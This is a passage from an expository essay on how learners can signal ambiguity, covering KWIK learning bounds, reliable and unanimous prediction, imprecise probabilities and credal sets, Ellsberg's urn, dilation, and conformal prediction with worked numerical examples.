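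- Bob and Cal come in. The owner predicts no fight, since both remaining hypotheses have Bob keeping the peace.
- Ann comes in alone. The two hypotheses disagree, and the owner says ⊥ for the third and last time.

On the third evening, the owner could answer without knowing who the instigator was. A KWIK learner only has to know the answer to the current case, and it can often work that out long before it identifies the true hypothesis.

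### Classes with infinitely many hypotheses

An infinite class can still have a small KWIK bound if each observed output rules out enough of it. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the learner must predict the distance from each input point to a hidden point in the plane. Suppose the first input is (0, 0). The learner outputs ⊥ and observes a distance of 5, which puts the hidden point on a circle of radius 5. The second input is (6, 0), and the learner outputs ⊥ and observes 5 again. The two circles cross at (3, 4) and (3, −4), so two hypotheses remain. Every point on the line through the two inputs is equally far from these two candidates, so the learner can answer 4 if the next input is (3, 0), and it can also answer for any other point on that line. The first input off the line gets a third ⊥, and after that the learner knows where the hidden point is. The KWIK bound is 3, and in d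 dimensions it is d + 1.

The environment could keep choosing points on the line indefinitely. The learner would then never find out which of the two candidates is right, but it would still answer every question correctly.

Noise makes the bounds much larger. For a coin of unknown bias, the correct output is the probability of heads, and each ⊥ lets the learner see one toss. The algorithm says ⊥ for the first T tosses, then gives the share of heads as its answer from then on. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of heads in T tosses differs from the true probability by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2Tε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for T gives the KWIK bound:

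B(ε, δ) = (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ)

With ε and δ both at 0.05, this comes to 738 tosses. Lowering the risk of failure, δ, to 0.001 only about doubles the number, to 1,521. Lowering the error tolerance, ε, to 0.01 with δ back at 0.05 raises it to 18,445.

After those tosses the learner stops asking, even if the coin is fair and each toss is still unpredictable, because 0.5 is then the correct answer. In this way KWIK separates ambiguity about the coin's bias from noise in the tosses.

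The path-cost problem is a case of linear regression with d unknown weights. Without noise, its KWIK bound is d, as the agent's trips showed. With noise, Li and colleagues report a bound of Õ(d³/ε⁴) for an algorithm by Strehl and Littman, where Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of weights multiplies this bound by about eight, and halving ε multiplies it by about sixteen. The algorithm predicts by least squares when an input is close enough to those it has already seen, and returns ⊥ otherwise.

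That bound is high partly because the environment can react to the learner. Balsubramani's (2015) survey of learners that may abstain, *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, notes a much better bound of Õ(d/ε²) when the environment must fix all its inputs in advance. An agent whose actions influence its inputs can't rely on that better bound. Li and colleagues knew of no bound for the hidden-point problem with noise, and they left open whether any general method turns a noise-free KWIK algorithm into one that tolerates noise.

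### Combining learners

A designer often doesn't know which class contains the true hypothesis. In that case, the *union algorithm* runs one KWIK learner for each candidate class. It answers only if every remaining learner makes a prediction and all the predictions agree. Otherwise it outputs ⊥, passes the correct output to the learners that abstained, and eliminates any learner that predicted incorrectly.

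In Li and colleagues' numerical example, inputs and outputs are single numbers. The output is the distance from the input to an unknown number c in one hypothesis class, and a straight-line function of the input in the other.

| Input | Distance learner | Line learner | Union algorithm | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | 2 |
| 8 | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 5/3 | ⊥ | 3 |

After two observations, each learner has only one hypothesis left in its class. The distance learner has c = 4, the only point at a distance of 2 from the number 2 and 4 from the number 8. The line learner has the line with slope 1/3 and intercept 4/3, the only one that passes through both observations. These hypotheses predict different outputs for the third input, so the union algorithm requests the correct output. It is 3, which eliminates the line learner, and the distance learner answers everything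 from then on.

For k learners, the number of ⊥s is at most the sum of their separate bounds plus k − 1, since each disagreement eliminates at least one learner. Here the bound is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. The run produced only three ⊥s because both learners abstained on the same inputs.

When the outcomes are noisy yes-or-no observations, a single observation cannot rule out a learner, because one that gave yes a probability of 0.9 may be right even if the outcome was no. Li and colleagues' noisy version adds up each learner's squared error on the inputs where the learners disagree, and drops the worse one only after enough of these observations to be confident. For two learners this can take up to (8/ε²) ln(3/δ) observations, which is about 13,100 when ε and δ are both 0.05, compared with one when there is no noise.

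### Knowing before acting

Algorithms like these can be combined to learn a model of an environment. If the environment has 10 states and 4 possible actions in each, the agent needs the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state, which makes 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 probabilities. Learning each one is a coin-learning problem, and running all 400 coin learners side by side gives a KWIK learner for the whole environment. Keeping the overall risk of failure at 0.05 means limiting each coin learner's risk to 0.05/400. With ε = 0.05, each then needs about 1,940 observations. Li and colleagues point out that most of the efficient reinforcement-learning algorithms of the time already worked this way.

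An agent with such a model can tell, before it acts, which parts of its plan rest on accurate predictions. Rmax plans as if everything unknown were as rewarding as possible. If the resulting plan stays where the model can predict, its predicted results are accurate, and no alternative can be much better, because Rmax chose this plan even after assuming the best about the unknown options. If the plan leads somewhere the model can't predict, the agent reaches a step where its predictor outputs ⊥, and it learns something there. The KWIK bound limits the number of ⊥s, and therefore the number of steps at which the agent behaves noticeably worse than it could.

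This is the main argument for an explicit signal. Without one, the agent on the middle path could not distinguish its sound estimate for the bottom path from its guess about the top path, because both were 14. Li and colleagues suggest the same approach for choosing between two options with unknown payoffs. The agent takes the better option when it knows both payoffs, and otherwise tries one it doesn't know. Where mistakes would be harmful, they note that the designer could keep the same predictor but have the agent avoid unknown options instead of trying them, or hand the decision to a person.

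A Bayesian can answer that the posterior already provides such a signal, and this is correct in noise-free problems with finitely many hypotheses. If the prior gives every hypothesis nonzero weight, the disagreement variance is above zero exactly when two hypotheses in the version space disagree, so asking whenever it is above zero is the same as enumeration. The two views use the same information in these problems, but they differ over whether a disagreement with a weight of 0.0001 justifies a question. With noise, the data seldom reduce any hypothesis's weight to exactly zero, so a Bayesian needs a threshold to stop asking.

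### Between PAC and mistake-bound learning

KWIK borrows from two older models of learning. In *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, the learner trains on a batch of labelled examples and must then be accurate on most new ones. In *mistake-bound* learning, which Nick Littlestone introduced in 1987, the learner must answer every time and may make only a limited number of mistakes.

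| | PAC | Mistake bound | KWIK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Random, from one fixed distribution | Any sequence | Any sequence |
| When the learner sees labels | In an initial batch | When it makes a mistake | When it says ⊥ |
| What the theory limits | The share of errors after training | The total number of mistakes | The total number of ⊥s, with no errors allowed |

A mistake bound limits the number of mistakes on any sequence of inputs, but doesn't indicate when they will occur. The last mistake might come on the millionth input, and nothing in the learner's output would distinguish it from a correct prediction. A KWIK learner flags every input it is unsure about before seeing the correct answer.

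Balsubramani shows that any KWIK algorithm that says ⊥ at most B times becomes a mistake-bound algorithm that makes at most B mistakes if it guesses instead of saying ⊥. Any mistake-bound algorithm can be turned into a PAC algorithm. Each conversion fails in reverse for some classes. For some classes, such as rules that require several features to be present together, the KWIK bound is exponentially larger than the mistake bound.

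### Reliable learning

Twenty years before KWIK, Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, described a learner that says "I don't know" unless all its candidates agree. They worked within Valiant's model, where examples are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and required the learner to produce a program that outputs "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". They called the learner *reliable* if its program never gives a wrong "Yes" or "No" on any input. A program that always answers "I don't know" would pass this test, so they added a second condition. With probability at least 1 − δ, the program must answer "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε of cases from the distribution. They called a learner that meets this second condition "probably almost always useful".

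Rivest and Sloan's example is the American tax authority's definition of a dependent. A simplified version combines several conditions, such as that the taxpayer must provide more than half of the person's support, and that a child must be under 19 or in college unless their income is low. Valiant had given strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can learn arbitrary formulas of this kind from examples alone, so Rivest and Sloan added a teacher who breaks the definition into small steps and teaches them one at a time. One step is "my child or my parent", another is "under 19 or in college", and later steps combine earlier ones.

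Each step joins just two conditions with "and" or "or", so there are few enough possible formulas for the learner to list all those that fit its examples. For the next step, it uses only examples on which all the formulas on each earlier list agree, because otherwise it can't be sure of the earlier values. The finished program checks the lists in the same way and outputs "I don't know" if the formulas on any of them disagree. With enough examples, every formula still on a list is right about nearly all cases from the distribution, so disagreements are rare. Rivest and Sloan imagine a disagreement over an underage great-great-great-granddaughter when all the generations in between are dead. The program can also report which step caused the "I don't know", and the learner can ask the teacher for more help with that step.

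Reliability still holds if the cases change after training, because it covers every possible input, but usefulness is guaranteed only for the distribution that supplied the examples. A reliable learner trained on the tank photographs would answer "I don't know" for every American tank in sunshine, and it would still count as useful by the definition, because such pictures never came up in training. If the weather on the battlefield differed from the weather in the photographs, its program might give almost no other answer. It also has no further chance to learn, whereas a KWIK learner can use the outcome it observes after each ⊥.

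### Unanimous prediction

Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) later applied the same idea to real data in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*. Their task was semantic parsing, translating an English question into a formal query that a computer can run. They had in mind questions such as how many painkillers to take, where "don't know" is much better than a wrong answer. Their system answers only if every mapping from words to query terms that fits its training data gives the same result.

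They treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words, each of which contributes certain terms to the query. Suppose the system has seen the translations of "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", but no example shows which word produces which term. The words of "area of Ohio" are those of "cities in Ohio", minus those of "cities in Iowa", plus those of "area of Iowa". Adding and subtracting the three translations in the same way gives the only possible translation of the new phrase. The KWIK agent worked out the cost of [0, 1, 1] by the same reasoning, using cost vectors instead of words.

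Infinitely many mappings may fit the data, so the system can't compare them all. Khani and colleagues proved that two are enough. They enlarge the set of mappings by allowing fractional values, then choose one mapping from the interior of the enlarged set and a second at random from a small ball around the first. If the mappings in the set disagree about a sentence, those that give the same translation as the first form a thinner slice of the set, like a line within a plane, and a random point has no chance of landing on that slice. So if the two chosen mappings agree about a sentence, with probability 1 all of them do. By contrast, the committee of two in the tank case missed the disagreement 98% of the time when brightness had a weight of 0.99, because the tank class contained only two separate rules and a random draw could easily pick the same one twice.

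Enlarging the set adds mappings that might disagree, so the system may answer fewer questions, but it never gives a new wrong answer.

On artificial data generated from a true mapping, the system made no errors, and with enough examples it answered everything. Khani and colleagues also compared it with a least-squares estimate that abstained whenever its output was too far from a whole number. They ran the comparison on the training subsets that favoured the unanimous system most and least. Its precision was 100% on both, meaning every answer it gave was right. On the unfavourable subset, the least-squares estimate gave wrong answers at every threshold they tried. When an adversary added or deleted terms in the training translations, the unanimous system answered less often, but its precision stayed at 100% as long as it was given the maximum number of changes.

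The test on real data used GeoQuery, a standard collection of 880 questions about American geography, such as "what river runs through the most states". Khani and colleagues trained the system on 600 questions and tested it on the other 280. It found the right query terms for 70% of the test questions and the right complete query for 59%, with no wrong answers. The best existing parser got 91.1% right but had no guarantee. Khani and colleagues caution that the figures aren't quite comparable, partly because the other parsers used more hand-designed features.

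The standard parser would get about 255 of the 280 questions right and about 25 wrong, while the unanimous system would get about 165 right and decline about 115. If somebody answers the declined questions and each is an equal burden, the unanimous system is the better choice when an error is more than about 4.6 times as bad as a declined question. Khani and colleagues suggest having the unanimous system certify the answers it can and leaving the rest to other parsers or people.

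The guarantee did not apply to GeoQuery, so the perfect score there is an empirical result. The guarantee assumes that a word always contributes the same terms, but in real questions "largest" means longest for a river and biggest for a city. Khani and colleagues handled such cases by using pairs of neighbouring words. They also removed training examples that no mapping could fit. Getting all 165 answers right is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 2%.

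The method can also help choose training examples. If a sentence's translation already follows from earlier examples, labeling it adds no information, so the system can skip it. When the system requested labels only for the other sentences, it needed half as many labels to answer the same share of test questions.

### Two assumptions

All the guarantees above depend on realizability. With only the brightness rule in its class, enumeration would never output ⊥, so it would never receive a label that could prove it wrong. The algorithm can detect that its class is inadequate only if it outputs ⊥ and no surviving hypothesis fits the label it receives, by which time it may have made many wrong predictions. Li and colleagues' definition still limits the number of ⊥s when the true hypothesis is outside the class, but no longer requires accurate predictions. They left adapting KWIK to such cases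 as an open problem, which later work on "agnostic" KWIK learning addresses.

The other assumption is that the class is tractable, both in the number of questions and in the computation needed. Balsubramani notes that storing every hypothesis in the version space can take an exponential amount of memory. The algorithms that avoid this exploit special structure. In noise-free linear regression, the learner stores at most d examples and checks whether a new input is a combination of them, instead of listing the infinitely many weights that fit. Khani and colleagues needed only two mappings because their enlarged set had no gaps or separate pieces. Rivest and Sloan's method needed a teacher. Li and colleagues knew of no general measure of a class that would determine its KWIK bound, so they had to work out the bound for each class separately.

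It is difficult to satisfy both assumptions at once. A designer who worries that the truth is outside the class can add more hypotheses, but the learner may then have to ask more questions. Under the union algorithm, adding a second class can increase the number of questions by up to that class's whole KWIK bound plus one, even if the truth was in the first class all along. With every possible rule in the class, the learner is back to memorization.

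## The imprecise view: one probability cannot show how little is known

A KWIK learner treats all surviving rules alike, so it may have to request many answers. A Bayesian learner weights the rules and may give the true one so little weight that it never requests an answer. Some philosophers and statisticians think the Bayesian's mistake is using a single set of weights. They propose that the learner keep every probability distribution its evidence allows and measure its ignorance by how much these distributions differ.

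The economist John Maynard Keynes made the complaint behind this proposal in 1921, in a book on probability that is now part of *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*. New evidence can raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but in either case, he wrote, "we have a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". He called the size of this basis the *weight* of the evidence. He found weight hard to measure, and thought we can only sometimes say which of two arguments has more of it.

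Suppose one gambler has tossed a coin a hundred times and seen about fifty heads, while another has never seen the coin and has no reason to favour either side. Both give heads a probability of 0.5. Their evidence is equally balanced, but the first gambler's evidence has far more weight, and a single probability doesn't show this difference.

### The argument for imprecision

The philosopher James Joyce is the best-known recent defender of imprecise *credences*, or degrees of belief, notably in papers of 2005 and 2010. The argument goes roughly like this:

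1. A rational person's attitude to a claim should match the evidence, both in the direction the evidence points and in how specific it is.
2. Some evidence is too thin or unspecific to favour one exact probability over its neighbours.
3. Someone whose beliefs form a single probability distribution nevertheless has an exact probability for every claim.
4. On such evidence, then, a single distribution is more specific than the evidence justifies. The person should instead hold all the distributions that the evidence does not exclude.

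Elga (2010), who argues against the imprecise view in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, gives a good example for the second premise. A stranger in the street pulls three objects out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. The evidence supports a 54% probability that the next object will be toothpaste no better than it supports 18% or 91%. More computing power would not help, because the problem lies in the evidence. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that declining to name a number can come from "a very clear and cool judgment" rather than a failure of introspection.

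Treating all the possibilities as equally likely gives an exact number, but that number depends on how one describes the possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) mentions the time that ice stays in a cloud and the rate at which it falls, which are inversely related. Suppose the time is between one and two hours. If all times in that range are equally likely, the probability that the ice stays less than an hour and a half is 0.5. If all the corresponding rates are equally likely, the probability is 0.67. Someone who knows nothing else about the cloud has no reason to prefer either description.

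A Bayesian can resist the first premise by denying that the probability of a single claim has to show how much evidence it is based on. The rest of the belief state might show that instead.

### Ellsberg's urn

Many people also choose in ways that don't fit single probabilities. Around 1960, Daniel Ellsberg asked people to imagine an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a bet pays $100 if it covers that ball's colour.

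| Bet | Winning colours | Chance of winning | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 | $33 |
| II | Black | 0 to 2/3 | $0 |
| III | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $33 |
| IV | Black or yellow | 2/3 | $67 |

The most common answers were to prefer I to II, and IV to III. Someone who maximises expected payoff and prefers I to II must think red more probable than black. Yellow wins under both III and IV, so preferring IV to III means thinking black more probable than red. Both cannot be true under a single probability distribution. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) concluded that these people were not maximising expected utility under any probabilities, although their behaviour was "deliberate and orderly". The axioms are those of the statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory infers a person's probabilities from her preferences. When Ellsberg presented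 the bets to Savage, he too made choices that violated the axioms.

A person who considers every mixture of black and yellow possible, and who compares bets by their lowest expected payoff, will choose I and IV. Ellsberg's own rule was less pessimistic. He thought people started from a best estimate and then acted as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than that estimate implied.

The preferences in the urn example are systematic, but that doesn't make them rational. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein think people are applying a habit from ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet often has an advantage. They can reproduce the choices with precise probabilities by assuming that the chooser suspects the odds are rigged. Some experiments have also found the pattern less often than its fame suggests.

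### Credal sets

The collection of distributions is called a *credal set*. The smallest probability that any member assigns to an event A is the *lower probability* of A, and the largest is its *upper probability*. In the urn example, drawing a black ball has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3.

In *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), a standard work on the subject, the statistician Peter Walley interpreted the lower and upper probabilities as prices. The lower probability is the most a person would pay for a ticket worth $1 if A happens, and the upper probability is the least she would sell it for. At prices in between, she neither buys nor sells. A precise Bayesian has one price, so she will always accept at least one side of any bet.

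The gap between the two numbers is an explicit signal of ambiguity:

gap(A) = upper(A) − lower(A) = 1 − lower(A) − lower(not A)

The second form follows because the upper probability of A is 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite. If the lower probabilities measure how far the evidence supports A and its opposite, the gap is what is left of 1 after subtracting both. With a single distribution, the gap is always zero.

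To update a credal set, the learner applies Bayes' rule to each member separately and drops any member that gave the data probability zero. Suppose the gambler knows that the coin lands the same way nine times in ten, and allows any weight between 0.1 and 0.9 on its favouring heads. The probability of heads on the next toss then lies between 0.18 and 0.82. The members move closer together as they are updated on the same tosses, and the interval narrows to 0.50 to 0.89 after one head and 0.89 to 0.90 after three heads in a row.

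Joyce compares a credal set to a committee in which each member has a complete set of precise opinions. The set contains information that intervals leave out. In Ellsberg's urn, black and yellow each have the interval 0 to 2/3, but the intervals alone don't show that every member's probabilities for the two colors add up to 2/3.

The gap is also an imperfect measure of Keynes's weight. If one reliable witness reports that a coin favours heads and an equally reliable one reports that it favours tails, the gap may be wide even though there is plenty of evidence. Wimmer and colleagues criticised mutual information on similar grounds.

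### From version spaces to credal sets

Credal sets also connect the Bayesian and KWIK views exactly. Suppose a finite class of noise-free rules contains the true one, and the credal set contains every prior over that class. The learner sees some labels and updates each prior.

- Every label has probability 1 under the rules that fit it and 0 under the others. Updating therefore reduces the weight of each refuted rule to zero and rescales the rest, so every updated distribution lies entirely on the version space.
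- Conversely, every distribution on the version space was one of the original priors, and the data leave it unchanged. The updated credal set is therefore exactly the set of all distributions over the surviving rules.
- For a new yes-or-no case, the predictive probability of "yes" is the total weight on surviving rules that answer "yes". If all the rules agree, this total is 1 for every member or 0 for every member, and the gap is 0.
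- If the rules disagree, one member puts all its weight on a rule that answers "yes" and another puts all its weight on a rule that answers "no". Mixtures of the two give every value in between. The interval runs from 0 to 1, and the gap is 1.

A learner that outputs ⊥ whenever the gap is above zero thus abstains on the same cases as the enumeration algorithm, and at most |H| − 1 times. The result is the same if the set excludes dogmatic priors, which give some rule zero weight, because the remaining priors still give probabilities arbitrarily close to 0 and 1.

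The credal set ignores the weights, so the gap for the American tank in sunshine is 1 however simple the designers think brightness is. This removes the dependence on weights that critics of the Bayesian view complained of, but the credal set, like enumeration, still needs a class that is neither too small nor too large.

A credal set can contain more than one prior without containing all of them. Suppose the designers can agree only that the tank-type rule deserves a weight between 0.0001 and 0.1. The probability of "US" then lies in the same range. If an error is a thousand times as bad as a question, a learner using the lowest weight would answer "Soviet", and one using the highest would ask. A learner that asks whenever any weight in the range favors asking is protected against a choice of weight that was too low, as long as the range includes a better one.

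### Starting from complete ignorance

The derivation required noise-free rules because a label can eliminate a rule, regardless of the rule's weight, only if the rule gives that label probability zero. With noise, updating a credal set that contains every prior leaves the set unchanged.

The earlier coin favours one side nine times in ten. If the set of priors now includes every weight from 0 to 1 on heads being the favoured side, the probability of heads lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by nine, so a hundred heads multiply them by 9¹⁰⁰. But for any final odds r, the set contains a prior with initial odds of r/9¹⁰⁰, so the interval is still 0.1 to 0.9. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. A learner that abstained whenever the priors disagreed would keep asking forever. The KWIK algorithm for a coin of unknown bias stops because it allows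 a small inaccuracy and a small chance of failure.

Walley was untroubled by this. He thought total ignorance a trivial state from which nobody should expect useful conclusions, and pointed out that sets with nearly minimal assumptions can learn perfectly well. For a coin of unknown bias, one such set contains every prior worth two imaginary tosses, divided between heads and tails in any proportion. After k heads in n real tosses, its members give the next head a probability of

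(k + t)/(n + 2), with t anywhere between 0 and 2

Before the first toss, the interval runs from 0 to 1. After fifty heads in a hundred tosses, it runs from 0.49 to 0.51. Its width after n tosses is always 2/(n + 2), which depends only on the number of tosses, so in this case it does behave like Keynes's weight. But the 2 is the number of imaginary tosses, which someone had to choose. With twenty imaginary tosses, the interval after the same hundred tosses would run from 0.42 to 0.58.

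Another suggestion is to drop priors from the set if they gave the data a very low but nonzero probability. A prior that still leaves the coin's direction open after a hundred heads must have given those heads a probability near zero beforehand. Dropping such priors would remove the inertia, but somebody would have to justify the cut-off, and the idea needs more work according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

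### Evidence that widens the gap

An observation can also make a credal set less precise. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this effect, called *dilation*, in 1993. In 2010, the philosopher Roger White used a puzzle about a coin to argue that dilation is a problem for the imprecise view.

White knows whether a claim X is true, and you know nothing about X. He writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side, then paints over the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. He tosses it, and it lands with "X" showing. What is the probability that the coin landed heads?

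Before the toss, the answer was 0.5. Now let x be your probability for the claim. The coin shows "X" if it lands heads and the claim is true, or tails and the claim is false, which has probability 0.5x + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5. So

P(heads | "X" shows) = 0.5x / 0.5 = x

Someone who knows nothing about the claim admits every probability x from 0 to 1 for it, so her probability for heads goes from exactly 0.5 to the whole interval. If "not X" had come up, her probability for heads would have been 1 − x, which gives the same interval. White finds this absurd. The toss seems to tell her nothing about heads, and if she knows she will have the interval from 0 to 1 whatever she sees, it is hard to see why she should have 0.5 now. On his view, she should have given the claim a probability of 0.5 at the start, and her probability for heads would then have stayed at 0.5.

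Defenders reply that what the coin shows is irrelevant to whether it landed heads only if x is exactly 0.5. A committee member with x = 0.9 moves her probability of heads to 0.9 after "X" and to 0.1 after "not X", and these average to the 0.5 she began with. Each member therefore does what White asks. The two resulting credal sets also differ, even though they give the same interval for heads, because the members who become confident of heads in one case become doubtful in the other.

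I find the reply convincing about belief, but it leaves a practical cost.

 

Suppose a bet wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails, and an agent judges bets by their worst-case expected value. Before she looks at the coin, the bet has an expected value of $2.50. After she looks, its expected value is anywhere from −$10 to $15, so she refuses it. She would therefore pay up to $2.50 not to look. For a precise Bayesian, free information never has a negative expected value. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, explore avoiding or limiting this problem by changing the updating rule or by restricting which credal sets count as reasonable.

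The credal set that reproduces enumeration never dilates, because labels only remove rules from it, and removing rules cannot make the remaining ones disagree where all of them agreed before. Dilation occurs in White's puzzle because the credal set there fixes the probability of heads at one half but leaves the probability of another proposition completely open.

### Refusing a sure gain

Elga's objection concerns action. He offers two bets on whether it will rain, one straight after the other, and describes both in advance.

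| | Rain | No rain | Expected value if rain has probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 | 15 − 25p |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 | 25p − 10 |
| Both | Win $5 | Win $5 | 5 |

A precise Bayesian accepts A if p is below 0.6 and B if p is above 0.4, so she always accepts at least one. Suppose another agent's interval for rain is 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A is worth between −$5 and $12.50 to her, and B between −$7.50 and $10. If she may refuse any bet that some committee member considers bad, she may refuse both, and so give up the $5 that accepting both would guarantee. Elga thinks no perfectly rational agent would refuse both.

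Elga then considers possible repairs. She could bet as if her probability were the midpoint, 0.45, but if the evidence justifies exact betting odds, there is little reason to object to exact probabilities. She could narrow her interval to 0.6–0.8 when she refuses A, but then she would have changed her mind about the weather without any new evidence about it. Or she could treat refusing both bets as irrational, even though each refusal is acceptable alone. Elga answers that A is already in the past when she is offered B. If she cares only about money, her beliefs and the payoffs from B are the same whether or not she was ever offered A, so the same choices should be open to her.

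Levi had already considered such cases and accepted that a rational agent may refuse both bets. Other philosophers found a decision rule that forbids imprecise agents from refusing both, as Elga acknowledged in an erratum, although the rule has odd consequences in other problems. Defenders of the imprecise view also doubt that a difficulty about choosing can refute an account of belief. People who can't rank two careers run into similar trouble over a series of choices, but few conclude from this that every pair of careers must have an exact ranking.

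The tank pictures can reproduce Elga's bets. If a learner sees an American tank in sunshine and then a Soviet tank under cloud, answering "US" both times will be right exactly once, whichever of the two rules is true. With a gain of 15 for a right answer and a loss of 10 for a wrong one, this guarantees a net gain of 5, while abstaining twice gains nothing. Under the KWIK protocol, however, the learner receives a label after its first abstention, and that label also settles the second picture. And if the loss for a wrong answer is 1,000, answering "US" twice guarantees a large net loss, so abstaining is better. Elga's argument is therefore strongest against a learner that abstains without finding anything out, in a setting where the loss from an error is small.

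Joyce also holds that credences are rational because of how close they are to the truth, which creates a further problem. For precise forecasts there are *strictly proper* scoring rules, such as logarithmic loss, under which a forecaster expects her best score only if she states her real probability. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, use a theorem that no strictly proper rule exists for imprecise credences to argue that Joyce cannot hold both this view of rationality and the imprecise view. Anyone training a system to report honest intervals therefore has no direct counterpart to the losses that encourage honest probabilities.

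### The precise Bayesian's answer

Precise Bayesians agree that the two gamblers described at the start differ, but they think the difference is in how much each gambler's credence would move in response to new data. The philosopher Brian Skyrms called a credence's resistance to such movement *resilience*.

Suppose both gamblers originally considered every bias equally likely. A single head then raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.67 for the gambler who has seen no tosses, but only from 0.5 to 0.505 for the one who has seen fifty heads in a hundred tosses. Before that toss, they had different *second-order distributions*, the probabilities they give to the possible biases. The first gambler's was flat, with a variance of 0.083, and the second's was concentrated around 0.5, with a variance of 0.0024. These variances are the disagreement term of the Bayesian split, so a learner that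 already computes posterior spread can measure weight without a credal set.

This captures most of what a learner needs to decide whether to ask, since a credence that one toss can shift a long way is worth testing. But it doesn't justify the choices in Ellsberg's urn. For a single bet only the 0.5 counts, so a precise Bayesian is indifferent between the two gamblers' coins. She could adjust expected values for resilience, but then she would be departing from orthodox Bayesian decision theory, as the imprecise agent does.

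Resilience also depends on the prior. A third gambler could start with the concentrated distribution before seeing any tosses, because she is sure that coins are roughly fair. Her beliefs about the coin would be identical to those of the gambler who watched a hundred tosses, so no one could tell from the beliefs alone whether they came from evidence or assumption. If a credal set contained both the flat prior and the concentrated one, the two would respond very differently to the first few tosses, and a run of heads would open a gap between them.

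A credence's resilience also depends on which new data the learner imagines. If the tank learner with a weight of 0.99 on brightness imagines more photographs from the same two days, it expects none of them to change its credence about the sunny American tank. A label for such a tank could overturn that credence, but the learner expects that label to be "Soviet" 99 times in 100.

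## Accepting a stated error rate: conformal prediction and selective classification

A learner with 99% of its belief on the brightness rule can be wrong about every sunny American tank, and examining its beliefs won't reveal the problem. Many statisticians therefore care more about how often the answers are wrong than about whether the beliefs are justified. They also consider KWIK too strict, because it allows no errors on any sequence of inputs, which for many classes takes an enormous number of questions. An operator may accept a known error rate if she knows the conditions under which it holds.

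*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, provides a stated error rate for almost any classifier. It outputs a set of labels instead of a single one, and the set contains the right label with a probability the operator chooses.

### Building a prediction set

Suppose a classifier reads handwritten digits, each of which is a 1, a 7 or a 9. For each digit it outputs a set of possible labels, and the operator wants that set to contain the right label 80% of the time.

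1. She sets aside nine digits whose labels she knows and which the classifier has not trained on. These are the *calibration set*.
2. She gives each of them a *score* for how strange the right label looks to the classifier. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right label. Say that the scores, in order, are 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.48, 0.65 and 0.81.
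3. She takes the eighth score, 0.65, as her threshold. With n calibration cases and a permitted error rate of α, the position of the threshold is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8.
4. For a new digit, the prediction set contains every label that would score at most 0.65, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.35.

| Probabilities of 1, 7 and 9 | Prediction set |
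|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | {1} |
| 0.50, 0.42, 0.08 | {1, 7} |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | Empty |

The guarantee requires the ten digits, nine old and one new, to be *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to come in any order. Independent draws from one distribution (*i.i.d.* data) are exchangeable. Ignoring ties, exchangeability makes the score of the new digit's right label equally likely to take any rank among the ten scores. The set misses the right label only if that score ranks ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 2/10.

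This argument doesn't require the classifier's probabilities to be accurate. A poor classifier produces high calibration scores, which lead to a high threshold and large sets, but the sets still contain the right label at the promised rate. Low error rates require a lot of calibration data. For an error rate of 5%, the operator needs at least 19 cases, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list and the set has to contain every label. For an error rate of one in a million, she needs at least 999,999.

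A set with two labels shows that the learner is unsure, but the reason could be ambiguity or noise. Before any tosses, a conformal learner that assumes only that tosses are exchangeable gives the set {heads, tails} for either of the gambler's two coins. The set for the fair coin keeps both labels. If the other coin has two heads, its 90% set shrinks to {heads} after nine tosses, because a tail would then be the strangest of ten outcomes. The sets therefore distinguish the coins over time, although no single set does. The gambler needed only one toss, because she knew that the second coin had two identical sides.

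### What a 95% guarantee permits

Taylor and colleagues consider conformal prediction as a way to find ambiguities. They grant that a conformal learner must usually give several labels for ambiguous cases to meet its stated rate. But they object that the method assumes exchangeability, which is only slightly weaker than assuming i.i.d. data, and that 95% coverage is not enough where even one error could be serious. At that rate, the system Christiano imagines would leave the right answer out of its set for about 5,000 of its 100,000 questions a day.

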